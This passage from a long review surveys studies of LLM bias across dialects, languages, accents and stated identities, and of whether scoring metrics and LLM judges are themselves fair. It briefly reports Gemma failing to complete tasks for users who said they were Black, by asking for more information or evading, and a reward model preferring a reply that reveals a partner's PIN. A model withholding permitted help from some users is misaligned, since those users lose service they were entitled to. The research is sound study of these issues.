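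Rule-based rewriting makes much larger tests possible. *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (Pan, Choi and colleagues, 2025) applied it to more than 35,000 questions from three benchmarks, in six varieties of English. When the questions were rewritten in AAE, GPT-4o mini scored 1.9 points lower on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, 0.7 lower on SciQ and 2.3 lower on MMLU. Three rules (dropping "is" or "are", using "it" for "there", and using "y'all") each explained at least 45% of the drop on the questions where they applied.

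Pan and colleagues put more weight on a second calculation, restricted to questions that the model got right in standard English. It gives larger drops, up to 21.6 points for a small model, Gemma 2B, on MMLU questions in Singaporean English. Yet Gemma's accuracy over all the altered questions was 34.1%, the same as in standard English. About 7% of all answers changed from right to wrong and about as many changed from wrong to right, but the restricted calculation counts only the losses. When a model guesses often, as Gemma must have done with an accuracy near the 25% expected by chance, this calculation will show a large drop for any change in wording.

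One of their unrestricted figures also mixes the effect of dialect with a difference in question difficulty. GPT-4o mini scored 71.5% on MMLU in standard English and 65.4% in Chicano English, a gap of 6.1 points. But the standard English score covers 11,672 questions, while the Chicano English score covers only the 6,772 that the dialect rules changed. Of the changed questions that the model got right in standard English, it still got 95.2% right in Chicano English. Its standard English accuracy on the changed questions was therefore at most 65.4/0.952 = 68.7%. So at most 3.3 points of the gap come from dialect, and the rest comes from the changed questions being harder.

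### A repeat on newer models

Yang (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, repeated ReDial with newer models, including GPT-5.5, after finding errors and duplicates in the original. In one prompt, a replacement meant for function names had turned "the newman conway sequence" into "the newman conway python_function". The corrected version has 1,200 pairs.

Every model was still less accurate in AAE, by 1.5 to 5.7 points. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-5.5's accuracy fell from 91.1% to 88.0%, which means about 35% more errors. This gap is smaller than GPT-4o's but no smaller than o1-preview's 2.6 points in 2024, though Yang's changes to the questions make the comparison with o1-preview loose. The loss is also more evenly spread, at two to four points on each of the four tasks.

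Yang also provides some evidence that AAE lowers accuracy more than other changes to the text do. In tests on smaller open models, AAE lowered accuracy by 3.1 points, while random typos, odd capitalization and translation into other languages each lowered it by 0.04 to 1.2 points. One suspected cause was that models split many AAE spellings into more pieces. When Yang made nine models read the text character by character, the gap widened in five and narrowed in four. So the way models split text when reading it is not the main cause, though it may still have affected what they learned in training.

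### When the label changes but no one knows the right one

*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) starts with 17,479 authentic AAE tweets instead of rewriting standard English. It uses a separate model to translate the tweets into standard English, then translates them back into AAE. Six open models with 14 to 70 billion parameters label the sentiment of each version as positive, negative or neutral.

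The tweets have no answer key, so the study measures agreement instead of accuracy. A plain comparison between the AAE and standard versions would also pick up translation errors. The study therefore keeps only tweets that received the same label in the original and the back-translated AAE, and whose back-translation AAE speakers judged natural. Its main score is

cDGI = P(same label in AAE and standard English | same label in both AAE versions).

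The score ranged from 0.87 for Gemma 3 to 0.53 for Llama 3.1 70B, so the models gave between 13% and 48% of these tweets a different label when the dialect changed.

The models were not necessarily wrong about 13% to 48% of AAE tweets, because either label might be the right one and some labels would change with any rewording. Suppose a model labels each version of a tweet independently, with a 70% chance of "negative" and a 30% chance of "neutral", whatever the dialect. The two AAE versions would get the same label 58% of the time, and all three versions would get the same label 37% of the time, so cDGI would be 0.37/0.58 = 0.64 even though dialect had no effect. Llama 3.1 70B often gave different labels even to the two AAE versions, so part of its low score is probably due to this kind of instability. The more consistent models provide better evidence of a dialect effect.

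The "correction" in the title concerns what the models would write next. After the words "But I ain't doing no dishes", five of the six models were more likely to continue with "I'm going to stay in my room" than "Imma stay in my room". Across the tweets, standard continuations were easier for all six to predict, even after an AAE opening. When forced to choose between two continuations, Gemma 3 usually matched the user's dialect, while DeepSeek-R1 split its choices almost evenly. A writing assistant that favors standard English could replace a user's voice without making an error that an answer key would catch.

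### Memorized questions, easy questions and artificial users

Models have probably seen many public benchmark questions during training, which can distort gaps in either direction. If researchers only add an identity or a biography, the question's wording stays the same, and the model may recall a memorized answer regardless of who is asking. The gap could then be larger on new questions. If they rewrite the question in a dialect, only the standard version matches the memorized text, which can make the gap too large. ReDial replaces the original function names in its programming tasks, which makes recall harder. Yang's translated questions also differ from the original wording, but models lost much less accuracy on them than on the AAE questions, so memorization probably doesn't explain the whole dialect gap.

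Some of these benchmarks are also too easy to show much of a gap. On SciQ, GPT-4o mini scored 97.7% in standard English and 96.1% in Singaporean English. The difference is only 1.6 points, although errors rose by 70%.

The hardest limitation to remove is that these experiments don't use real requests from real users. Few people put a biography before a science question, although a chatbot that remembers earlier conversations may hold similar information. Dialect tests have the same problem. In *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English*, De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever (2026) point out that synthetic AAE may reproduce stereotyped patterns, and that authentic samples have mostly come from social media and song lyrics, which are often stylized. They took 100 five-turn excerpts from recorded interviews between AAE speakers who knew each other well, and searched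 them for five well-known grammatical features, such as "she fun" for "she is fun". In 37 of the excerpts, they found none of the five.

If AAE speakers also use these features sparingly when they type to a chatbot, a benchmark that puts many of them in every question will overstate the gap they experience. The benchmark could also understate the gap, since real messages may contain local references, unstated context and typos that the test lacks.

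## Experiments scored on the quality of open-ended answers

Researchers use very different metrics to compare the open-ended answers, such as emails and advice, that two groups of users get. Many papers call the result a quality gap, but only some of these metrics measure quality.

### What the scores capture

Suppose that people from two groups ask the benefits assistant how to appeal against a refusal. Researchers could compare the replies on any of the following:

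- Correctness. Someone checks whether the free text gives the right deadline and the right form, using facts collected beforehand.
- Rated quality. People or an LLM judge score or rank the replies with a rubric, a written description of what a good reply contains.
- Tone and style. Software measures how warm, formal or hesitant the replies are, often by counting words.
- Distance. Software measures how much the replies to one group differ from the replies to the other, without judging either.

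The generative bias score needs a metric on which a higher number means a better reply. Correctness and rated quality meet this condition if the facts and the rubric are sound. Tone doesn't, because a warmer or more formal reply isn't always better. The score also changes sign when groups A and B trade places, whereas a distance between their replies stays the same, so it can't show which group gets the worse replies.

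A distance can still limit how large a quality gap could be. Let P and Q be the distributions of replies that two groups get to the same request. The total variation distance between them is

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(o) − Q(o)|,

summed over all possible replies o. This is the share of one group's replies that would have to change for the two distributions to match. If the quality scale runs from m_min to m_max, then

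|G| ≤ (m_max − m_min) × TV(P, Q).

On a scale from 1 to 5, a distance of 0.1 therefore allows a quality gap of at most 0.4 points. With a large distance, there may be a large gap in either direction or no gap. The limit applies only when the distance is measured on the complete replies. Most studies compare only a few extracted features, and two sets of replies can match on those features but differ in other ways.

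### Free text checked against facts

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which researches disinformation and extremism, tested how six models answer election questions in English and Spanish (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026, *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*). It asked each model 20 questions about each of ten US states in both languages, which gave 2,400 answers. Five of the questions for each state contained a misleading claim, for example about voting machines. The accuracy comparison uses only the other 15, which were ordinary questions about matters such as registration and postal voting, so it rests on 900 answers per language.

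Before scoring, the researchers listed everything a complete answer to each ordinary question needed, including deadlines and exceptions. A language model flagged possible errors, and seven analysts then classified each answer as "accurate and complete", "incomplete", "outdated" or "inaccurate". "Incomplete" meant the core answer was right, but a voter who followed it could still miss a deadline, have a ballot rejected or be turned away. Unlike most metrics in this area, this score depends on what could happen to the user.

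In English, 71% of the answers were accurate and complete, compared with 55% in Spanish. Outdated or inaccurate answers made up 12% in English and 18% in Spanish, which accounts for six of the 16 percentage points between the two languages. Most of the other ten points came from incomplete answers, which a test that checked only the core answer would have missed.

The gap ranged from 7 points for GPT-5.5 (89% in English and 82% in Spanish) to 24 for DeepSeek V4 Pro (64% and 40%). Even Gemini 3.5 Flash, which had the second-highest accuracy in English at 84%, scored more than 20 points lower in Spanish. Each model answered each question once. If the English and Spanish answers are treated as separate samples, the overall gap has a margin of error of about 4 points, so chance is unlikely to explain it. For GPT-5.5 alone, the margin is about 8 points, although pairing the questions across languages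 should narrow it.

Inconsistent scoring could also create a gap between languages, so the analysts compared the English and Spanish answers to the 25 questions with the largest differences. Correcting mistakes in those cases would mostly shrink the differences, so scoring is unlikely to explain the remaining gap. The gap may be larger or smaller elsewhere, since de la Fuente and colleagues chose states with recent rule changes or disputes. They also reached five of the six models through developer interfaces, which can behave differently from the consumer apps.

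The language of the question made little difference to how often the models refuted misleading claims. The Spanish disadvantage therefore seems to come more from detailed local rules than from a general weakness in Spanish. This would fit de la Fuente's suggestion, in a press summary from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, that models have fewer Spanish sources to draw on. Spanish election answers were also less accurate in an earlier test, where more than half contained incorrect information, compared with 43% in English (Fortune, 2024).

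Stated identities made much less difference when Zhang and colleagues tested them on AmbigQA, a set of ambiguous questions. The model has to list the possible readings of each question and answer all of them. Its F1 score falls if it omits a correct answer or adds a wrong one. Across 18 identities, the average deviation was 0.40 points for Llama 3.3, 0.47 for Qwen3 and 0.65 for gpt-oss, on a scale from 0 to 100. Llama's typical deviation was less than 2% of its score of about 26. When they removed irrelevant identities from the prompt, the deviations fell to between 0.11 and 0.17 points, which suggests that noise explains only a small part of the original spread. Scores varied most between education levels, which also mattered in Poole-Dayan and colleagues' biographies.

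### Ratings of helpfulness

A speaker's voice can signal a group to a model even when the words are identical. For *The Voice Behind the Words*, Bokkahalli Satish, Minixhofer and colleagues (2026) wrote 40 questions and a second version of each with hesitations. They used voice cloning to produce all 80 in six English accents, with one male and one female voice per accent. Three speech models each gave written replies to the 960 recordings. An LLM judge, given no information about the voices, then rated the 2,880 replies for helpfulness from 1 to 5.

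Accent made no significant difference to the ratings when the three models were pooled (p = 0.33). Subgroup averages ranged from 3.15 for the female Eastern European voice to 3.62 for the female Southern British voice. Noise probably inflates this gap of 0.47, because it is the difference between the highest and lowest of 12 subgroups. The judge also gave a large share of replies a 3, which makes small differences hard to see.

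The share of poor replies is easier to interpret than the average. The judge rated 41.7% of replies to the female Eastern European voice 1 or 2, compared with 25.0% of replies to the female Southern British voice. Most of the poor replies were vague rather than wrong, and their median length was 269 characters, compared with 517 for replies rated 4 or 5. Two of the models produced almost all of the 879 poor replies, while the strongest model, Qwen3-Omni, produced only 4.

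Direct comparisons gave stronger evidence of a gap. When the judge had to choose between replies to two accents, replies to the Eastern European accent won 142 times and lost 192 times (p = 0.007). Multiplying the p-value by six, because this accent was picked out as the worst of six, gives about 0.04. That figure still overstates the evidence, because the same replies appear in several comparisons and Bokkahalli Satish and colleagues chose some of the scenarios for having shown the most bias in the ratings.

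They also asked 18 people to pick the most and least helpful of four replies to different accents. They analysed the choices with a Plackett–Luce model, which gives each accent a worth π. The chance that people prefer a reply to accent a over a reply to accent b is

π_a / (π_a + π_b).

Replies to the mainstream US accent had a worth of 0.202 and replies to the Eastern European accent had a worth of 0.114, so people would prefer the reply to the US accent about 64% of the time. Replies to the Eastern European and Chinese accents ranked significantly below those to the US accent. Rankings of the same kind by the LLM judge showed no significant differences, which raises doubts about using LLM judges to measure such gaps.

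The main weakness is that each combination of accent and gender had only one voice. The effect of an unusual voice, or of a flaw in cloning it, would be mistaken for an effect of accent, just as the effect of an unusual name can be mistaken for an effect of race. For one model, LFM2-Audio, poor speech recognition may also have contributed to the differences between accents. When asked to transcribe the recordings, it had a word error rate of 57% for the Eastern European accent and 15% for the Southern British one, partly because it sometimes answered the question instead of transcribing it.

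The judge also compared respectfulness, and 88% of those comparisons were ties. Researchers who measured only respectfulness would have concluded that the models treated all the accents alike.

### Tone and style

A study can also find differences in tone that may not affect how useful the answers are. In *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction*, Amiri-Margavi, Gholami Davodi and colleagues (2026) sent 30 prompts asking for career advice to GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B. They sent each prompt under eight identities that combined age, gender and place of birth, such as "I am a younger male immigrant professional". Neither model refused any request. Both had to follow a fixed format of about 120 to 150 words, so differences in length could hardly affect the results.

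For each reply, the researchers calculated a sentiment score from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive) and counted words that signal hedging, politeness or discouragement. Llama's average sentiment was 0.55 for older immigrant women and 0.75 for younger immigrant men (p = 0.047). GPT-4 used 0.40 hedging expressions per 100 words for older US-born women and 0.73 for younger US-born men (p = 0.012). If replies are 150 words long, this difference is about one extra "might" in every second reply.

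These differences may well be due to chance. Eight identities form 28 pairs, and the study compared each pair on four measures for each of two models, which makes 224 tests. If identity had no effect, about 11 of them would still have p-values below 0.05. A Bonferroni correction for just the 28 pairs would raise the smallest p-value reported above to about 0.34. Amiri-Margavi and colleagues reported uncorrected values and described their findings as exploratory.

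Even if the differences are real, it is unclear which group is worse off. "You might ask for a raise" sounds less confident than "Ask for a raise", but it may be the more honest advice. Praise is similarly hard to interpret. WIA Report's *Study Finds AI Models Give Girls More Praise and Less Constructive Criticism* (2026) describes a Stanford-led test in which four models gave feedback on 600 essays by middle school students. When the prompt said that the writer was a girl, the feedback contained more praise and less constructive criticism than when it said the writer was a boy. The girls' feedback would get a higher sentiment score, although the boys may have learned more about how to improve.

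A study of workplace writing that drew press attention in October 2026 raises the same question. *It's How You Ask* (Van Koevering and Field, 2026) took 427 real requests for emails, job applications and resignation letters and had GPT-4 rewrite each one twice, once to add features that linguists have found more often in women's language, such as "maybe", "isn't it?", "we" and "lovely", and once to remove them. Four models, including GPT-4, then answered both versions. *When 'I think' costs you* (Dobson, 2026) described the finding more broadly, reporting that chatbots give "less polished" workplace writing when prompts use language more common among women.

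Replies to the women-associated versions tended to use shorter words, be easier to read and be less formal. The effects were clearest for emails and job applications, though many individual comparisons were not significant. The cue was the style of the request rather than a stated gender. When Van Koevering and Field added a man's or a woman's name for the sign-off, it had virtually no effect.

Whether this is worse service depends on the document. Plain language may weaken a job application but improve an email to a team. Some of the difference may also come from text outside the document. In the paper's example, the reply to "Let's compose an email together" began with a friendly remark to the user before the draft. Such remarks make a reply less formal even if the email is just as good.

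Van Koevering and Field argue that the models do more than mirror the style of the request, partly because the formality of the prompt explained at most 3.7% of the variance in the formality of the email replies. This is weak evidence against mirroring, because a difference in averages between two equally large sets of replies can be important and still explain little of the variance. A difference of d standard deviations explains d²/(d² + 4) of the variance, so 3.7% corresponds to a gap of about 0.4 standard deviations.

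The rewritten prompts probably also exaggerate the style of most real ones. Hedges occurred in only 5.1% of the WildChat prompts the researchers examined, and tag questions like "isn't it?" in 0.66%. The experiment is good evidence that this style can change a reply, but it can't measure how much worse the replies to women are in practice.

### Similarity to a reference text

Some studies score each reply by its similarity to a reference text. Like a quality metric, this gives a signed score, but it penalizes good replies that differ from the reference. *Dialect vs Demographics* used this method to compare users who state an identity with users whose dialect suggests one. The researchers gave two open models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-VL 8B, the openings of 2,219 Wikipedia sentences about gender, race, religion and politics, and asked for a one-sentence response. In the explicit condition, the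 prompt described the user as a White, Black or Singaporean man who works as a sales executive. In the implicit condition, only the dialect of the instruction changed, between standard English, AAE and Singaporean English.

The study measured quality with BERTScore, which compares the meanings of the words in two texts, here the response and the original Wikipedia text. When the user's identity was stated, the score was 0.008 lower for Black users and 0.010 lower for Singaporean users than for White users. In the dialect comparison, it was 0.003 lower for AAE and 0.007 higher for Singaporean English than for standard English. The statistical tests were highly significant because the study had more than 24,000 responses, but no one has shown that users would notice a difference of 0.01 in similarity to Wikipedia.

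The paper concludes that users do better by sounding like members of a group than by saying they belong to it. Scores were about 0.015 higher without a stated profile, a larger difference than any between groups. But only the prompts that stated a group also gave the user's gender and job, so the difference may not come only from how users signal their group. Gemma also more often failed to complete the sentence for users who said they were Black, mostly by asking for more information or otherwise evading the task.

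One of the paper's examples shows how a similarity score can mislead. A model gave the Black sales executive and the White one much the same answer about anarchism in Algeria, but ended the Black executive's with "Good luck with your sales work." The added sentence makes the response less similar to Wikipedia, and perhaps patronizing, but no less accurate.

The study also measured how negatively each response portrayed its subject. Responses to dialect prompts were more negative, but in one case they were also more useful, at least for a user who wanted the facts. When the prompt explicitly identified the user as Black or Singaporean, the models referred vaguely to a former congressman's "legal trouble". When the instruction was in dialect, they stated that he had been convicted and had served time in prison.

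### Distance between groups' answers

Other researchers drop the reference and compare the groups' answers with each other. Zhong, Teku and Tandon (2025), in *Prompt Fairness*, had a Llama model rephrase prompts as if a White woman, White man, Black woman or Black man were asking. A second model answered them. The researchers converted each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, called an embedding, and sorted the embeddings into four clusters. They then compared how often each group's answers fell into each cluster, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

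JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), where M = ½(P + Q).

Here KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how poorly one distribution approximates another. The JSD is zero if two groups have the same mix of answers and grows as the mixes become more different. The largest divergence between groups was 0.28, which fell to 0.22 after the researchers made the rephrasings neutral and combined several answers.

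The divergence can't show whose answers were worse. The same paper also had a task with known answers, predicting from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000. The divergence on this task was largest between prompts in the style of a Black woman, which had the lowest accuracy of the four groups (60%), and prompts in the style of a Black man, which had the highest (75%). It would have been the same if the two accuracies had been swapped.

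The rephrasings are also a problem. In one example, the model that wrote the "Black female" version produced a caricature that began "Hey girl" and included the word "edumacation". It then added a refusal to use stereotypes, and all of this became part of the prompt. The second model got the answer wrong, but the stray refusal could have caused the error as easily as the dialect. The study by Zhong and colleagues is therefore better evidence of how models react to other models' stereotypes than of the service Black women get.

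Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *VIBE*, played recordings of real people to 12 audio models instead of using artificial users. The gender recordings came from 91 actors speaking the same 12 sentences, and the accent recordings came from 406 non-native English speakers reading the same paragraph. The models then did five open-ended tasks, such as suggesting hobbies for the speaker or assessing the speaker as a job candidate. Another model extracted attributes from each response, such as the suggested hobbies, and the researchers measured how far each group's distribution of attributes was from the average across groups.

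With two groups, the paper's score equals 100 times the total variation distance between the groups' distributions. The highest score was 46, for hobbies that the model DeSTA suggested to men and women. A distance of 0.46 leaves an overlap of 54%, although the paper says the distributions barely overlap at this level. The average across models was 14 for hobbies and 2 for job assessments.

Their test for noise is a strength of the study. They shuffled the speakers between groups 10,000 times and recalculated the score each time to see how large it would be if group made no difference. They shuffled speakers rather than recordings because one person's recordings are not independent. This baseline matters because a larger score is not necessarily significant. In the accent test for hobbies, one model's score of 16.4 was not significant, while another's score of 5.6 was.

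The models suggested cooking and yoga more often to women, and hiking and martial arts more often to men. This is good evidence of stereotyping, but it doesn't show that either group got worse advice. A low bias score doesn't prove good service either. Lin, Hirota and colleagues point out that most models rated nearly every job candidate as average, so they scored well on that task because their ratings hardly depended on the speaker.

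### Should different users get different answers?

If people need different things, giving everyone the same answers can serve them unequally, even though stereotyped hobbies seem like a clear case for doing so.

In this invented example, the benefits assistant can send either a standard reply or a special reply for people who have worked abroad, and each reply helps only the people who need it. The special reply is the one needed by 20% of group A and 60% of group B. The table compares three ways of choosing which reply to send.

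| How the assistant chooses | Distance between groups' replies | Group A helped | Group B helped | Quality gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard reply for everyone | 0 | 80% | 40% | 40 points |
| By group: standard for A, special for B | 1 | 80% | 60% | 20 points |
| By need, after asking about work abroad | 0.4 | 100% | 100% | 0 points |

A content gap of zero is the wrong target here, because the policy that achieves it has the largest gap in quality. The policy with no quality gap gives the groups different mixes of replies.

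Wang, Phan and colleagues make the general case for such differences. They built eight benchmarks with 16,000 questions to test difference awareness, the ability to treat groups differently when the context calls for it. Some questions depend on facts, such as whether the US military draft applies to both men and women, and others on values, such as which of two insults does more harm. The scoring covers two mistakes, ignoring a relevant difference and drawing an irrelevant one. Across ten models, they found existing methods of reducing bias can make models worse at recognising relevant differences. The user's own group can also matter, since the right answer to "Do I have to register for the draft?" depends on the user's sex.

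The opposing argument is that identity is usually a poor proxy for need. In the table, choosing a reply by group helps more people than sending everyone the standard reply, but it still fails 40% of group B because it gives them what other members of their group need. Models also often have to infer identity, and Eloundou and colleagues' warning about inferring traits from names applies equally to voices and writing styles. A woman who writes "maybe we could draft an email" has not asked for a less formal email, and a man's voice is little evidence that he would enjoy martial arts.

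Both sides could accept the last row of the table, where the assistant asks about the need itself. Asking takes the user's time and may require private information, but it removes most of the reason for relying on group membership. The two sides would still disagree about requests where the assistant can't ask, or where identity predicts the need so well that ignoring it would leave many people worse off.

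The method of Zhang and colleagues tries to separate identities that matter to a question from those that don't. Before answering, a language model checks whether removing the identity from the question would change the information needed to answer it. If not, the model deletes the identity. For instance, it keeps "Jewish" in a question about a religious duty of Jewish men, but deletes the remark that the user is in high school. In a sample of 500 rewritten questions, people agreed with 98.8% of the decisions. The mistakes included removing "woman" from a question about what it means when a woman has short hair, and keeping "full-time worker" in a question about whether Americans work longer hours than they used to.

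Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a model can adapt its style without changing the content, by comparing answers for a high school student and a person with a PhD. Telling the model to suit its style to the user increased the difference in reading level, but on TruthfulQA and AmbigQA it also made correctness less even. When the model wrote a neutral answer first and then changed only the presentation, reading levels still differed substantially and correctness stayed more even. This is evidence that style can vary without a gap in correctness, though education is an imperfect guide to the reading level a person wants.

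For workplace writing, Van Koevering and Field suggest training models to write for the document's audience instead of following the style of the request. An email to a client would then be equally formal no matter who asked for it. They are wary of automatically standardizing users' prompts because this could override styles people chose on purpose.

An evaluator can allow for legitimate differences by basing the rubric on what each user needs. In the election test, de la Fuente and colleagues did this for place of residence. Voters in Texas and Michigan need different instructions, and the test had a separate set of facts for each state, so the two groups could get different answers that both counted as accurate and complete.

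## Studies that test whether the quality metric is itself fair

A rubric based on each user's needs, like the one in the election test, works only if the people or models applying it are equally reliable for every group. Otherwise part of the measured gap comes from the scoring.

Let q be the true quality of a reply, meaning how well it serves the person who asked, and let e = m − q be the error of the metric m. Averaging over each group and subtracting gives

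measured gap = true gap + (mean error for A − mean error for B).

An error that is the same for both groups, such as a judge's general severity, cancels out.

Suppose the benefits assistant's replies are equally good for both groups, with a true average of 4.1. It answers group B in their own dialect, and the LLM judge deducts 0.2 points from any reply in dialect. The measured gap is then 0.2, although the true gap is zero. With 150 replies per group, the 95% interval runs from 0.02 to 0.38, as before. With 1,500, it runs from 0.14 to 0.26, and with 15,000, from 0.18 to 0.22. More data makes the office more certain of a gap that doesn't exist, because the interval accounts only for random error.

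A judge's bias can also hide a real gap. Suppose the replies to group B are 0.2 points worse because they leave out deadlines, but they are also longer, and the judge adds 0.2 points for length. The measured gap is then zero, and with enough replies, an equivalence test would wrongly indicate that the assistant serves both groups equally well.

A judge can also create a false gap by being less accurate for one group, even if it isn't biased for or against that group. Suppose 90% of the replies to each group are acceptable. The judge correctly classifies 95% of both acceptable and unacceptable replies to group A, but only 80% of each for group B. It then accepts 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 5% = 86% of the replies to group A and 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 20% = 74% of those to group B. If only half the replies to each group were acceptable, it would accept 50% for both groups, and there would be no false gap.

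Researchers usually test a metric by writing two versions of a text that have the same content and are meant to be equally good, so any difference in scores is treated as error. The weakness of this method is that the two versions may not be equally good.

### Metrics that compare a reply with a reference

BLEU and similar metrics give a reply a higher score when it shares more words with a reference text. If the reference is "You need to send the form by Friday", the reply "You gotta send the form by Friday" contains six of the reference's eight words. "You need to send the form by Monday" contains seven, so a count of shared words gives the reply with the wrong deadline a higher score. If the assistant writes "gotta" mostly to group B, that wording lowers group B's scores and creates a gap between the groups.

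BERTScore and similar metrics compare meanings using a language model's numerical representations of words, which can carry stereotypes. *BERTScore is Unfair* (2022) compared five model-based metrics with five that count overlaps. One reference was "The CEO helped the nurse because the nurse needed help". BERTScore gave the sentence 72.5 out of 100 when "she" replaced the second "the nurse" and 53.4 when "he" did, although the reference doesn't indicate the nurse's gender. Across 396 such pairs, the average difference was 7 to 21 points for the model-based metrics and less than 1.3 for the overlap metrics.

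The overlap metrics probably did well here because neither "he" nor "she" appears in the reference, so both versions lose the same credit. The researchers traced the error in MoverScore, one of the model-based metrics, to its matching "she" with "nurse" but "he" with "the". The bias depended more on how a metric used its language model than on which model it used. Bias was highest in BLEURT, which is trained to predict human ratings, and the paper suggests that this training added bias.

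These figures overstate how much a gap between male and female users would shift. The paper rescaled each metric so that the lowest and highest scores in the test became 0 and 100. It also averaged absolute differences, so errors in opposite directions did not cancel out, although "she" gained points for a nurse and lost them for a manager. If a chatbot wrote short biographies for its users, BERTScore might give scores that are too low for female managers and too high for female nurses, and the net effect would depend on the mix of jobs.

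Newer metrics have replaced BERTScore in much research, but *Dialect vs Demographics* still used it in 2026 to report gaps of about 0.01. BERTScore is unreliable for measuring gaps that small because it is sensitive to pronouns.

### Reward models

Developers train a reward model on pairs of replies in which someone has marked the better one. They use its scores to train chatbots, and evaluators can use the same scores to compare reply quality across user groups. A reward model trained on little dialect text may score such text inaccurately.

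In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested whether 17 reward models are as accurate in African American English (AAE) as in standard English. They took 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse reply, and used software rules to rewrite the prompts and replies in AAE. A reward model is accurate on a prompt if it scores the better reply higher. All 17 were less accurate in AAE, by 1 to 7 percentage points and 4 on average, and the drop was significant for 12 of them. In one example, a user asks for a partner's iPhone PIN. The reward model preferred a refusal in standard English, but in AAE it preferred a reply that gave the PIN.

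The models also scored AAE replies lower than the same replies in standard English, with standardized differences between 0.44 and 1.03. This looks like the deduction in the benefits example. But on 2,365 pairs in which people had translated real AAE texts into standard English, six models scored the standard English version higher, nine scored the AAE version higher and two showed no significant difference.

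Neither test is ideal. AAE-speaking linguistics students had earlier rated the output of the pronunciation rules at only 3.01 out of 5 for naturalness, so the models may have given it lower scores because it was awkward. The human-written texts were mostly tweets, which Mire and colleagues had to score without a prompt, and reward models are not trained for that. The study is good evidence that reward models are less accurate on AAE produced by rules, but weak evidence that they score AAE lower when people write it.

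Mire and colleagues also found that when the prompt was in AAE, all 17 models preferred a reply in standard English. Whether this is an error depends on what AAE speakers want. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which AAE speakers rated a chatbot that used AAE as less trustworthy and less suited to its role than one that used standard English.

*DialectLLM* (Oh, Vicinanza and colleagues, 2026) found a similar preference among speakers of six other varieties, including Indian, Irish and Nigerian English. Participants compared two versions of a chatbot's reply, one with all the grammatical features that speakers use and one with only those that linguists and other native speakers considered suitable for a chatbot. They preferred the second version in 81% of pairs and the first in 4%. For some dialects, the annotators said that chatbots should avoid up to 90% of the grammatical features in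 a standard reference database.

If group B dislikes being answered in heavy dialect, some of the judge's 0.2-point deduction is correct, but it would be an error if the judge deducted the points because of the dialect in the user's message.

### LLM judges in different languages

A language model's accuracy as a judge depends on the language of the answers. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness or Fluency?*, gave seven models, including GPT-5.1, multiple-choice questions in 15 languages and asked them to pick the better of two answers, one right and one wrong. Accuracy was highest in European languages, lower in Asian ones and lowest in Swahili and Yoruba, where two of the models did little better than guessing. Differences between languages were smaller in mathematics and engineering than in subjects such as psychology and business.

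In a second test, one answer was in English and the other in another language. Zhou and colleagues measured the preference for English as

accuracy when the right answer is in English − accuracy when the right answer is in the other language.

For example, a judge that is right 90% of the time in the first case and 70% in the second has a preference of 20 points. When the question was in English, most judges preferred the English answer. When it was in the other language, their preferences varied. Aya Expanse still almost always preferred the English answer, while M-Prometheus, a model trained to judge in many languages, almost always preferred the answer in the other language.

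One possible explanation is that judges favour text that is easy for them to predict, which is usually English. For M-Prometheus, Zhou and colleagues found only a modest correlation, of about −0.3 to −0.4, between the model's preference for an answer and how hard that answer was to predict. When two answers were equally predictable, M-Prometheus still leaned more towards the English one if the other was in Chinese. Adjusting scores for predictability would therefore remove only part of the bias.

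Yin (2026), in *Does the Judge Prefer English?*, reached a different conclusion about preference. Yin translated 419 instructions, each with a better and a worse response, into Chinese and into a natural mixture of Chinese and English. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts for four inexpensive judges (a tie counts as half right) and the percentage of verdicts that changed between English and Chinese.

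| Judge | English | Chinese | Mixed | Verdicts changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 78.8 | 72.8 | 73.0 | 14.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.9 | 74.3 | 74.4 | 14.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87.8 | 83.7 | 82.9 | 11.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 90.5 | 87.8 | 88.9 | 11.1 |

Some of these changes are probably ordinary instability, but more of them were for the worse than for the better. When moving from English to Chinese, GPT-4.1 Mini's verdicts changed from right to wrong on about 10% of comparisons and from wrong to right on about 4%. A judge like this would understate how much better one assistant is than another for Chinese-speaking users, because its errors pull the verdicts towards an even split.

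Yin then had the judges compare a good English answer with its Chinese translation. They called a tie in 82 to 98% of cases and otherwise chose Chinese more often. The study design may explain the conflict with Zhou and colleagues, who made the judges choose between a right and a wrong answer, whereas Yin allowed ties between two answers with the same content. The studies also used different models, and Yin tested only one language besides English. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a judge favours English without testing that judge on the languages being compared.

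Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, gave five models correct answers in up to 25 languages and asked whether the answers were correct. They measured agreement across languages with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.54 at best and below 0.4 in every other test.

Those low kappa values are hard to interpret when nearly all the verdicts are the same. GPT-3.5 had a kappa of only 0.14 on reading questions, where it accepted 97.7% of the answers. These two figures imply that it gave the same verdict in any two languages about 96% of the time. Llama 3.3 had almost the same kappa, 0.15, when judging translations, but it accepted only 54% of them, and its verdicts in two languages agreed about 58% of the time. Llama 3.3's inconsistency is a serious problem for measuring gaps, while GPT-3.5's is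 a minor one. The acceptance rate in each language is more useful than kappa for estimating a gap.

### LLM judges and dialects

There is less evidence on dialects. Faisal, Rahman and Anastasopoulos (2024), in *Dialectal Toxicity Detection*, asked three small models to rate how toxic statements were in 60 language varieties. They started with English statements that people had rated, then produced the other varieties mostly with translation software and rules. They reported average consistency scores of 49% between models and people, 99% across languages and 96% across dialects.

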